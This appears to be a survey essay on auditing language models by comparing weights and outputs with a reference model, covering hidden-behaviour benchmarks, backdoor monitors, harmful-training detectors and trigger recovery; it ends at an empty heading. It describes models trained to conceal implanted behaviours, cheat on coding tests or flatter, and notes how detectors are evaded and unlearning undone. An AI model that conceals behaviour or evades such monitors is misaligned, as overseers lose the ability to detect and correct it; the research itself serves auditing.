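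The backdoor result is also weaker than a hundredfold increase suggests. Aranguri and McGrath tried two backdoored models, and both produced the hidden phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts without amplification, so a patient tester could have found it by standard sampling. As with scaled weights, amplification would find nothing if the backdoor had no effect without its trigger. The most useful test would be a model that never produces the phrase in practice without the trigger but whose logits still shift slightly. The researchers say future work would benefit from a better model organism.

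The Llama and OLMo models are also tiny by current standards. Developers have started to apply the method to larger models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on the method.

### Working back to the real rate

Amplifying a behaviour inflates its rate, but a researcher who knows how the rate changes with the strength of amplification may be able to estimate the real rate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, tried this with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests because the direction associated with refusal has been removed from its activations. They mixed the two models' logits in different proportions to produce a series of intermediate models.

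As the mixture moved towards the original model, the logarithm of its rate of complying with a request fell roughly linearly, as long as the rate was below 50%. The researchers measured this line where compliance was common and extended it to the original model, where compliance was too rare to measure without sampling many responses. They used the estimates to separate requests the original model answered at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never answered. This was as accurate as sampling the original model directly and took up to 30 times fewer responses.

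A reader of the post objected that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the original model calls the user a buffoon once in 100,000 responses and a numbskull once in a million, while the unsafe version almost always says "numbskull". Mixing in more of the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon". Extending the line back to the original model gives an insult rate of one in a million, about a tenth of the real rate.

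Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then amplified the difference in the opposite direction, past the original model, so that insecure code became common again. One task was to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can reveal something about the secret. A sample of 2,000 ordinary responses usually contained no failures. When the researchers went past the original model by 4.5 times the fine-tuning change, 124 of 1,024 responses failed.

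Their method, ALE, calculates the real rate by multiplying the amplified rate by exp(−s × d), where d is the distance back to the model of interest and s is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. For example, if 10% of responses fail at one setting and each step back divides the rate by ten, the rate four steps back is 1 in 100,000. To find s, ALE uses the two models' token probabilities to calculate how quickly each failing response becomes more likely as amplification increases, then averages over all the failures.

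Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured by direct sampling. The tests covered only one base model and short pieces of code. The results also support the reader's objection. In one task, none of the 21 failing programs sampled directly from the fine-tuned model appeared among the amplified failures. The extrapolated rate was still only 31% too high. Importance sampling, a standard alternative that reweights each amplified failure by how likely it is in the real model, gave about 1% of the true rate. On two other targets, extrapolation was far off, giving about an eighth of the measured rate for one and five times the measured rate for the other.

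Amplification favours the kinds of failure that training changed most, but the real model's most common failure may be of another kind. An auditor can therefore estimate the failure rate roughly correctly and still miss the failures users would encounter.

### Reading the difference without generating text

Both uses of amplification depend on the program writing something informative. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that this can fail when training has made a token more likely but the token is still very unlikely. Suppose training raised the log-odds of "cake" from −15 to −14 in a passage about football. Raising the word's probability to 1% would take an α of about 9.4, which would also make every other difference between the models more than ten times its original size. The text might become incoherent before "cake" appeared.

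Diff Mining (ICLR 2026) runs both models on existing text, usually 1,000 passages from ordinary web pages, instead of generating new text. At each of the first 30 positions in a passage, it subtracts the reference model's logits from the later model's, with no α to choose, and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token was recorded. The most frequent tokens form a profile of what fine-tuning promoted, even though the passages may be unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

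Kocher and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes, such as the need for frozen butter. To hide the topic, they mixed in up to twice as much general pretraining text. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The lens averages the difference between two models' activations on random text and looks for related tokens. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture. A GPT-5 agent that could question both models also guessed the topic better with the Diff Mining list than with the lens's results.

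The lists can reveal things that never appear in a model's output. One model had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Another had been trained to play a guessing game without ever outputting the secret word, "smile". Its list included "selfies", "emojis" and "photos".

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. On ordinary web text, "AI" was among the 100 most promoted tokens at about 60% of positions, the programming language "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues matched the most promoted tokens to at least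 a third of the 52 beliefs.

They made these matches using the list of beliefs, which an auditor would not have. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are specific enough to be convincing, but "Tech" and "math" could match many beliefs by chance. The words also included "for", "in" and "to". Even a good match reveals only the subject of a belief. For example, "Aluminum", "iron" and "copper" came from a belief that reward models like to see the atomic numbers of elements, which would be hard to guess from the metals alone.

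What appears depends on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief that reward models favour such words in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who used only English web pages would probably have missed both.

Because a model may have learned several things at once, Kocher and colleagues also sorted the tokens into groups with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They built a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, kept the largest increases in each row and set the rest to zero. NMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One groups tokens that tend to rise together, and the other gives the strength of each group at each position. For a model trained on false facts about cakes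 and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

Most of these models had learned one narrow subject, which makes detection easier than after ordinary training, so Minder and colleagues call for more realistic case studies. Adding general text to the training data made the cake tokens less prominent and in many cases also promoted pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suspect that the earlier model had learned to avoid such words and that training on web text brought them back. An auditor could mistake this side effect for the purpose of the fine-tuning.

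A simpler way to compare two models is to have a language model read their answers and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into recognisable features. But the language model can report only differences that appear in the answers, so Kocher and colleagues recommend running Diff Mining near the start of an audit to help decide what to ask about. An auditor who finds "chocolate" in the list can ask both models for a few dozen recipes and check which of them adds chocolate to dishes such as soup.

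## Can the strongest direction of a weight change isolate a hidden behaviour?

Suppose a developer trains a model to flatter users and then trains it to deny doing so. Amplifying the weight difference would strengthen both the flattery and the denial, but an auditor wants to amplify only the flattery. A simple method the auditor could try is to take the SVD of each matrix in the weight difference and keep only the largest component. To test this, researchers need models in which they know both the behaviour and the training that hides it.

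### The AuditBench models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, and has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

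The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. For transcript distillation, they trained the adapter on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour without describing it, and 3,000 ordinary conversations.

Many of the models then named their behaviour when asked about themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used answers from which another model had removed the confession. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) used these cleaned answers too, but also penalised the original confessions, and cut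 the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. The models still showed the behaviours. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model by questioning it and then making ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit counted as a success if a language model judged any of the ten guesses to be right. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

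### Prompting tools and white-box tools

Three of the tools changed how the agent prompted the model. Text completion gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling had the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling supplied the first words of the model's answer. Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once and the agent received all the results. Petri, a separate auditing program, supplied summaries of conversations it had already held with the model.

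| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations. The others were a second steering vector, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts middle-layer activations into likely tokens) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations). With SFT concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on transcript-trained models. With KTO concealment, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat on both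 kinds of model.

These scores depend on the agent as well as the tool. The agent never used simple text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

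Scaffolded user sampling worked best where the behaviour depended on who was asking. The model that favours Anthropic's researchers wrote user messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to try. With SFT concealment, the agent identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. None of the white-box tools helped the agent identify it.

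How a model had learned its behaviour affected audit success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 22.2% of the time on transcript-trained models with KTO. In the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Keeping one component of each matrix

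None of the white-box tools in AuditBench used the reference model. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues added it in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference. Their method, SVD rank truncation, subtracts the reference model's weights from the later model's, takes the SVD of the difference in each matrix and keeps only the largest component. The matrix becomes

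W_truncated = W_reference + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then questions the model with these weights. The truncated change still has one component in every matrix that training altered, so if training altered hundreds of matrices, hundreds of components remain.

The researchers got the idea from the singular values of the AuditBench adapters. In many matrices, one component was much larger than the rest. They measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest:

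stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A stable rank of 1 means the largest component is the whole change, and a stable rank of 2 means it accounts for half of the change's squared size. In an adapter for a Qwen 3 14B version of one AuditBench model, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the largest component held the implanted behaviour and the smaller ones held the concealment. They called this speculative because there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to store two behaviours in separate components.

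In a toy example, truncating a weight change to its strongest direction isolates the hidden behaviour only if implanting the behaviour changed the weights more than the concealment training did. Suppose the behaviour adds diag(3, 0) to a matrix and the concealment adds diag(0, 1). The total change is diag(3, 1), with a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1, and truncation leaves diag(3, 0), which is exactly the behaviour. If the behaviour instead adds diag(1, 0) and the concealment adds diag(0, 3), the stable rank is the same, but truncation keeps only the concealment.

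The behaviour and its concealment can also merge into a single component. Suppose both changes respond to the input (1, 0), and the behaviour adds (3, 0) to the output while the concealment adds (0, 1). Together they add (3, 1), which is a rank-one change with a stable rank of 1. Truncation removes nothing from it, so the concealment stays with the behaviour. This could easily happen with a question such as "Do you have any unusual habits?", which might trigger both the behaviour and the training to hide it. A low stable rank therefore shows that truncation will keep most of a change, but it doesn't show which behaviour will be kept.

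AuditBench suits this method because each model's weight difference is the sum of two low-rank changes. Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first adapter, trained a second one for concealment and added the two together. The adapters don't completely separate the behaviour from its concealment, because the concealment training also included 1,000 transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, to stop the model from losing it.

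### How well truncation worked

The researchers gave each truncated model 15 general prompts that invited it to reveal any unusual traits. GPT-5 read the 15 answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Over nine repetitions, it identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of transcript-trained ones.

Truncation changed how the model that favours Anthropic's researchers responded when invited to confess. With the full adapter, it made general remarks about sometimes hedging too much. With the truncated adapter, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher and then as an ordinary user.

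The success rate on document-trained models is more than twice the 40.2% that Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved by ordinary chat on those with SFT concealment, but some of the difference may come from GPT-5 being a better investigator. Scaffolded text completion is a more demanding comparison than ordinary chat. Using it, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 86.6% of document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% of those with KTO, without seeing any weights. Truncation may still be the better tool for these models, but its lead over the best prompting tool is modest.

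Truncation to one component also failed on a model with many hidden behaviours, which had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models. Its adapter had much higher stable ranks than the adapters in AuditBench. GPT-5 had only ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten beliefs. It identified none when each matrix kept one component, and three beliefs when each kept two or three. With three components, it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. An auditor who doesn't know how many behaviours to expect would have to try several ranks.

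### Why document-trained models are easier

The prompts asked the model to describe itself, which favours models that have learned a description. Even perfect truncation would only undo the concealment training, and transcript-trained models rarely confessed before that training either. Sheshadri and colleagues report that most of them did not confess reliably. If each answer had an independent 9% chance of containing a confession, 15 answers would contain at least one about 76% of the time, well above 38%, but confession rates differed between behaviours. A better test would give the truncated transcript-trained models ordinary tasks and look for the behaviour itself.

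Adapters trained on documents also had lower stable ranks than those trained on transcripts, so the largest component leaves out more of the weight change in transcript-trained models. The researchers suggest that the behaviour and the concealment may be harder to separate in those models.

The amount of training may explain part of this difference. With eight examples per step, 40,000 documents give 5,000 training steps, while 6,000 transcripts give 750, and half of those transcripts are ordinary conversations. The learning rate was the same, so document training had more opportunity to produce a large change, which the later concealment training would be less likely to outweigh. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to check by training on 6,000 documents instead.

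The behaviours could also differ in strength, since AuditBench does not match how often its document-trained and transcript-trained models show them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to give models of about 1 billion parameters harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. It controlled for strength by adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

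Four white-box tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and the training methods ranked differently from one quirk to the next. Rewriting the training data also affected how easily the tools found the quirk, even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same. When Szablewski and colleagues trained a new model on the answers of a quirky model from another family, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. They did not test truncation, but their results make it risky to assume that document training always makes a quirk easy to find, or that a technique that succeeds on AuditBench's document-trained models will work on a behaviour that arises by accident.

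### Adversarial decoding

The second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference. This is meant to surface tokens that concealment training has made too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. On AuditBench, it performed as well as truncation.

Logit-difference amplification can bring back a concealed behaviour because a word that concealment training has made rare may still be more likely than in the reference model. Suppose a model was 40% likely to begin an answer with a word that leads to a confession, and concealment training cut this to 0.5%. The reference model, which lacks the behaviour, gives the word a probability of 0.005%. The word is still 100 times as likely as in the reference, so amplification with α = 1 multiplies its probability by 100. This raises it to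 50%, or about a third after renormalising. If concealment training had instead cut the probability to 0.001%, below the reference model's, amplification would have reduced it further. Amplification can therefore expose a confession only if concealment training has not pushed its probability below the reference model's.

Adversarial decoding also works when the reference is a model prompted to behave safely, instead of the model from before fine-tuning. Naphade and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a way that an auditor can reverse.

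### Concentrated in the weights, or easy to elicit?

Naphade and colleagues conclude from the truncation results that the behavioural changes are geometrically concentrated, meaning that a single direction in each matrix accounts for most of the change. Another possible explanation is that the document-trained models were always close to revealing their behaviour, so almost any disturbance of the concealment would have exposed it.

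Experiments on other models show that a behaviour can be concentrated in the strongest direction of a weight change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies models that pick up another model's liking for an animal from training data that does not mention the animal. The researchers kept only the largest component of the change in each weight matrix and measured how much of the preference remained.

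| Adapter | Share of squared size in the largest component | Preference with the full change | Preference with the largest component only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 85% | 53% | 31% |
| Rank 8 | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Rank 128, L1 penalty | 37% | 80% | 71% |
| Rank 256, L2 penalty | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In the rank-8 adapter, less than half of the weight change, measured by size, carried nearly all of the preference. In the rank-2 adapter, 85% of the change carried only a little over half of the preference. The size of a part of the change is therefore a poor guide to how much of a behaviour it carries, and the low stable ranks in AuditBench alone do not show that the largest component holds the behaviour.

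*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) makes a similar distinction for classifiers that learn shortcuts, cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Keeping only the largest components of the fine-tuning change preserved accuracy and reduced reliance on shortcuts. This result depended on the order of the components rather than on how much of the total size the largest ones held, because the shortcuts were not confined to a tiny remainder.

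Full fine-tuning can spread a change much more widely. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* examines a 3-billion-parameter model in which the largest 128 components of each matrix accounted for only 42.5% of the squared size of the change, on average over 252 matrices. Scaling up the components that remain after truncation may not help. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that fully fine-tuned models stopped answering coherently when their weight changes were truncated and the remaining components were scaled up to the size of the original change. A method that works on LoRA adapters may therefore fail on a model whose developer retrained every weight.

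There is also good evidence that behaviours are easy to elicit from document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion found more than four fifths of the behaviours in AuditBench's document-trained models just by leaving out the chat format. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* reports a similar result for models trained on documents containing false facts. Its method also leaves out the chat format, starts the model on an empty string or a single word such as "The", and then applies logit-difference amplification. A language model read 50 of the resulting texts and summarised what the fine-tuning had taught, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5, where 4 or more required specific details.

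The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens, which needs the model's activations, averaged 2.42. Without amplification, the average was 3.71 for the versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, so most of the content came out when the model wrote freely. For the versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, the average was only 1.82, so vague openings alone were not enough to bring out the facts in the larger models.

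Much of what surfaced was unrelated to the intended facts. A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in texts from all five subjects, as a baking researcher in one and a chemist studying Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing her. Synthetic documents leave many such traces, which may be one reason so many methods succeed on the models trained on them.

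Adversarial decoding makes it harder to establish that the hidden behaviour is concentrated in the strongest direction of the weight change, because it matches truncation without selecting any direction in the weights. If the safety-prompted reference is the fine-tuned model itself, both sides of the comparison have identical weights, so whatever the contrast reveals cannot depend on isolating a component of the weight difference.

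An auditor could test this further by removing only the largest component. If the behaviour depends on that component, it should disappear from ordinary tasks as well as from confessions. Keeping only a randomly chosen component, scaled to the size of the largest, would show whether any small part of the change is enough. Shrinking the whole weight difference would show whether truncation works merely by weakening the concealment. For AuditBench, the most informative comparison would be with the first adapter alone, because truncation is supposed to imitate removing the second.

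*Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* uses the largest singular directions of a weight change to detect when a model is using a backdoor. Detecting a behaviour this way does not show that the directions isolate it, because a direction can reliably indicate a behaviour without containing all of it.

The transcript-trained models are the better test, because neither prompting nor truncation reveals much of their hidden behaviour. That behaviour has still left some accessible trace. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven Qwen 3 14B versions with KTO concealment could be distinguished from the original model by lightly retraining both on related behaviour.

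## Can a weight change be read without knowing what to look for?

After SVD rank truncation alters a model, someone still has to ask it the right questions. Researchers have also tried to read the weight difference more directly. Some look for unusual inputs while the model runs, and others try to infer from the weights how a developer trained the model, which phrase triggers a backdoor or what topic the model is hiding.

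### Watching the changed directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight difference to decide what to monitor. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write the results of the attention and feed-forward blocks into the model's activations, subtract the reference model's versions, and compute the SVD of each difference. They keep only u, the direction in which a component writes, from the 20 largest components of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.

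While the model runs, a program computes the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. This is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each direction, the program records the lowest and highest similarity found in ordinary conversations. If any token in a new input has a similarity outside the range for a direction, the program flags the input and widens that range to include the new value.

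Suppose fine-tuning strengthened the direction (0, 1), and activations from ordinary conversations have cosine similarities to it between −0.2 and 0.4. The program passes an activation of (3, 1), whose similarity is 0.32, but flags (3, 2), whose similarity of 0.55 is outside that range. The program can flag a new behaviour without anyone guessing what the fine-tuning taught, as long as that behaviour pushes activations further along a changed direction than ordinary text does.

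The false-alarm rate falls as the program sees more text. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 2/n chance of setting a new maximum or minimum for a given direction. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. The program monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model (it skips the last three layers), so the limit after 50,000 conversations is about 4.6%. The measured rates were lower, probably because one odd conversation often sets records along many directions.

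### Backdoors and unlearned topics

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. For eight of the nine, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations by the time the model had finished answering, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. For the ninth, it flagged only 67%, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with rarer trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70%, so the common words are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

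The quality of the backdoored models also mattered. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, often produced incoherent text. In that set, the monitor flagged 56% of triggered conversations for one type of trigger and 73% for another. After the researchers retrained the models on better data, these rates rose to 100% and 93%.

Zhong and Raghunathan illustrate the method with a direction from one model that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. The direction came from the twelfth-largest component of its matrix, so keeping only the largest component would have discarded it.

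They also monitored three models that developers had trained to forget something. The program flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model trained to answer them with nonsense. It flagged only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking in the third model.

The same directions can undo this kind of training. Replacing an activation a with a − (a · u)u removes its component along a flagged direction u. In the third model, this recovered 77% of the original performance on the biology questions and 39% on the hacking questions. In the model trained to produce nonsense, it raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82% when combined with a short addition to the prompt. Recovery was harder in the Harry Potter model, perhaps because its training had changed the knowledge more deeply.

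Zhong and Raghunathan then tried an open-ended audit of three ordinary chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, and asked GPT-5.1 to summarise what these had in common. The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo 7B and two in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also used emojis most often, in 25 of 50 suitable answers. But OLMo used them in 13 and Llama in only 3, despite having almost the same number of emoji directions, so the count is only a rough guide to behaviour.

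The audit can find a backdoor only if one of the million conversations contains its trigger, so Watch the Weights is better suited to catching a backdoor's first use than to finding the backdoor in advance.

### Scoring a whole model

An auditor may instead want to judge a model before anybody uses it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to tell from the weights alone whether a developer had fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. They adapted a singular-vector detector from Watch the Weights, and it scored only 0.57 to 0.66.

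Their own score, TRACE, compares an unknown model with models whose training they know. They start from one reference model and fine-tune some copies only on harmful answers, some only on refusals of harmful requests and some only on useful tasks such as coding. The average weight difference of the first group is μ_C. They average the other two groups' weight differences, with equal weight, to get a harmless reference, μ_N. For an unknown model with weight difference τ, they find the non-negative numbers a and b that bring a μ_C + b μ_N as close as possible to τ. The score is

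s = a / (a + b)

If μ_C were (1, 0) and μ_N were (0, 1), a weight difference of (0.2, 0.6) would score 0.25. The score gives the model's position between the two references but does not mean a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 examples for each and varying the share that were harmful. Ranking the models by TRACE score gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of harmful examples, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. TRACE separated models trained on 5% harmful examples from harmless models with an AUROC of 0.995, but the AUROC was only 0.72 for models trained on 1%.

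Training on harmful answers also exposes a model to harmful requests, so the score could reflect only the subject matter. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same requests, in the same order and with the same random seed. One model in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE still distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.988. The score also hardly changed when the researchers quadrupled the dataset but kept the same share of harmful examples. Longer training enlarged the weight differences but usually did not raise the scores of harmless models.

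The score is less useful for judging how dangerous a model is. Across 300 models, it correlated with the success rate of attempts to extract harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. After the researchers accounted for the type and amount of training, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.52. Most of the original relationship therefore came from the difference between harmful and harmless training.

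### Do the two studies disagree?

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four base models. The last column is for a detector that measures only the overall size of the weight difference.

| Models to separate | TRACE | Adapted singular-vector detector | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and ordinary training, familiar data | 0.911 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Compliance and refusal, same requests | 0.988 | 0.566 | 0.744 |
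| Harmful data from a different dataset | 1.000 | 0.613 | 0.643 |
| Newly written data | 1.000 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

TRACE did better on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This may be because every harmful model in the unfamiliar-data tests was trained on data with at least 5% harmful examples, which made these models easier to recognise.

The singular-vector detector differs considerably from Watch the Weights. Its LoRA adapters changed only the query and value matrices in each attention block, whereas Watch the Weights monitors two other matrices, where the weight difference would have been zero. Bao and colleagues therefore applied SVD to the query and value matrices, left out the activations and scored each model by how much its singular directions overlapped with those of the reference models.

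This version also discards information that seems important for the task. It keeps the input directions v but ignores the output directions u and the singular values, so it cannot distinguish the change u vᵀ from −u vᵀ, which has the opposite effect. Training a model to comply with a request and training it to refuse the same request could easily produce changes with similar input directions but different output directions. This may be why the detector did worst on that comparison.

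The results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor checks for unusual inputs, while TRACE classifies how a model was trained. The low AUROCs suggest that overlap between singular directions is a poor way to identify harmful training, but they do not show that the original monitor would miss a triggered prompt.

TRACE also depends on knowing what to look for. On models trained to give toxic answers after a trigger word, it had an AUROC of 0.23, so it usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding eight backdoored reference models for each base model raised the AUROC to only about 0.35, while adding 24 raised it to 0.72. An auditor who suspects a new kind of training would first have to train many reference models that way.

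### What the shape of an adapter reveals

A classifier trained on known adapters has a similar limitation. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences in the data, so some adapters learned to favour the more harmful answer and others the less helpful one.

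Paul then computed the SVD of each matrix in the adapters and gave a simple classifier three kinds of measurement: the size of the change, how evenly it was spread over the components, and how closely its directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. The classifier separated every pair of categories perfectly, including the harmful and unhelpful adapters, which differed only in their training data.

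The direction of the weight change was the most informative measurement. Paul looked for the main axes along which the DPO adapters varied. The largest axis separated harmful from unhelpful training and was almost unrelated to training length, which appeared on the second axis. The size of the weight change became useful once the type of training was known. Among the harmful adapters, those with larger weight changes complied with more harmful requests (rank correlation of about 0.99).

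The perfect scores are limited evidence because the test sets contained only two to five adapters per category. The healthy adapters also came from a different training method than the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate them by detecting DPO. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters avoids this problem, but Paul tested it on only five adapters.

Paul also made ten adapters by converting steering vectors into weight changes. A classifier trained to separate DPO adapters from healthy ones rated all ten healthier than every DPO adapter, an AUROC of 0. However, models with these adapters produced gibberish, so the result may reflect broken adapters more than a difference in training method. TRACE transferred better between methods. Using references made with LoRA, it ranked fully fine-tuned models in nearly the right order, and the reverse also worked.

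Bao and colleagues included a detector based on Paul's measurements in their comparison, and it scored between 0.63 and 0.68. But they used only one layer and left out the direction measurements, so this was not a full test of Paul's method.

### Recovering part of a trigger

An auditor can't learn from a suspicious score which words set off a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to find those words without running the suspect model. In one example, a small model learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:".

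If a model has learned to detect a word, its early layers probably respond to that word in a new way. Khilar therefore runs the reference model to get each token's activation, measures how strongly the difference between the suspect and reference models' weights acts on that activation, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by the result.

The raw ranking is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the training data. Rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this by taking the same measurements on several harmless fine-tunes of the same model, and five are enough. Each token's final score is the number of standard deviations by which the suspect model's value exceeds the average for the harmless fine-tunes.

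For example, suppose "the" has a raw value of 10 in the suspect, and the harmless models average 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" has a raw value of 4, and the harmless models average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The final scores are 0.4 for "the" and 5 for "ledger", so "ledger" ranks higher.

In the real experiment, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two types of small model, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure in writing before creating these triggers, which rules out tuning it to fit them. Still, the main results come from an artificial task and models with well under a billion parameters.

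An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer recovered the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method scanned, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and an auditor would not know which place to trust.

Even a correct result does not show which weights make the backdoor work. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the reference model, and the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The scanned weights contained a trace of the trigger, but the behaviour did not depend on them. Khilar therefore warns against treating the size of a weight difference as evidence of what causes a behaviour.

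One reason may be that the model has several ways to recognise the trigger. In a 32-layer model, no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. A researcher who ablated only a few layers at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

### Training a model to describe its own change

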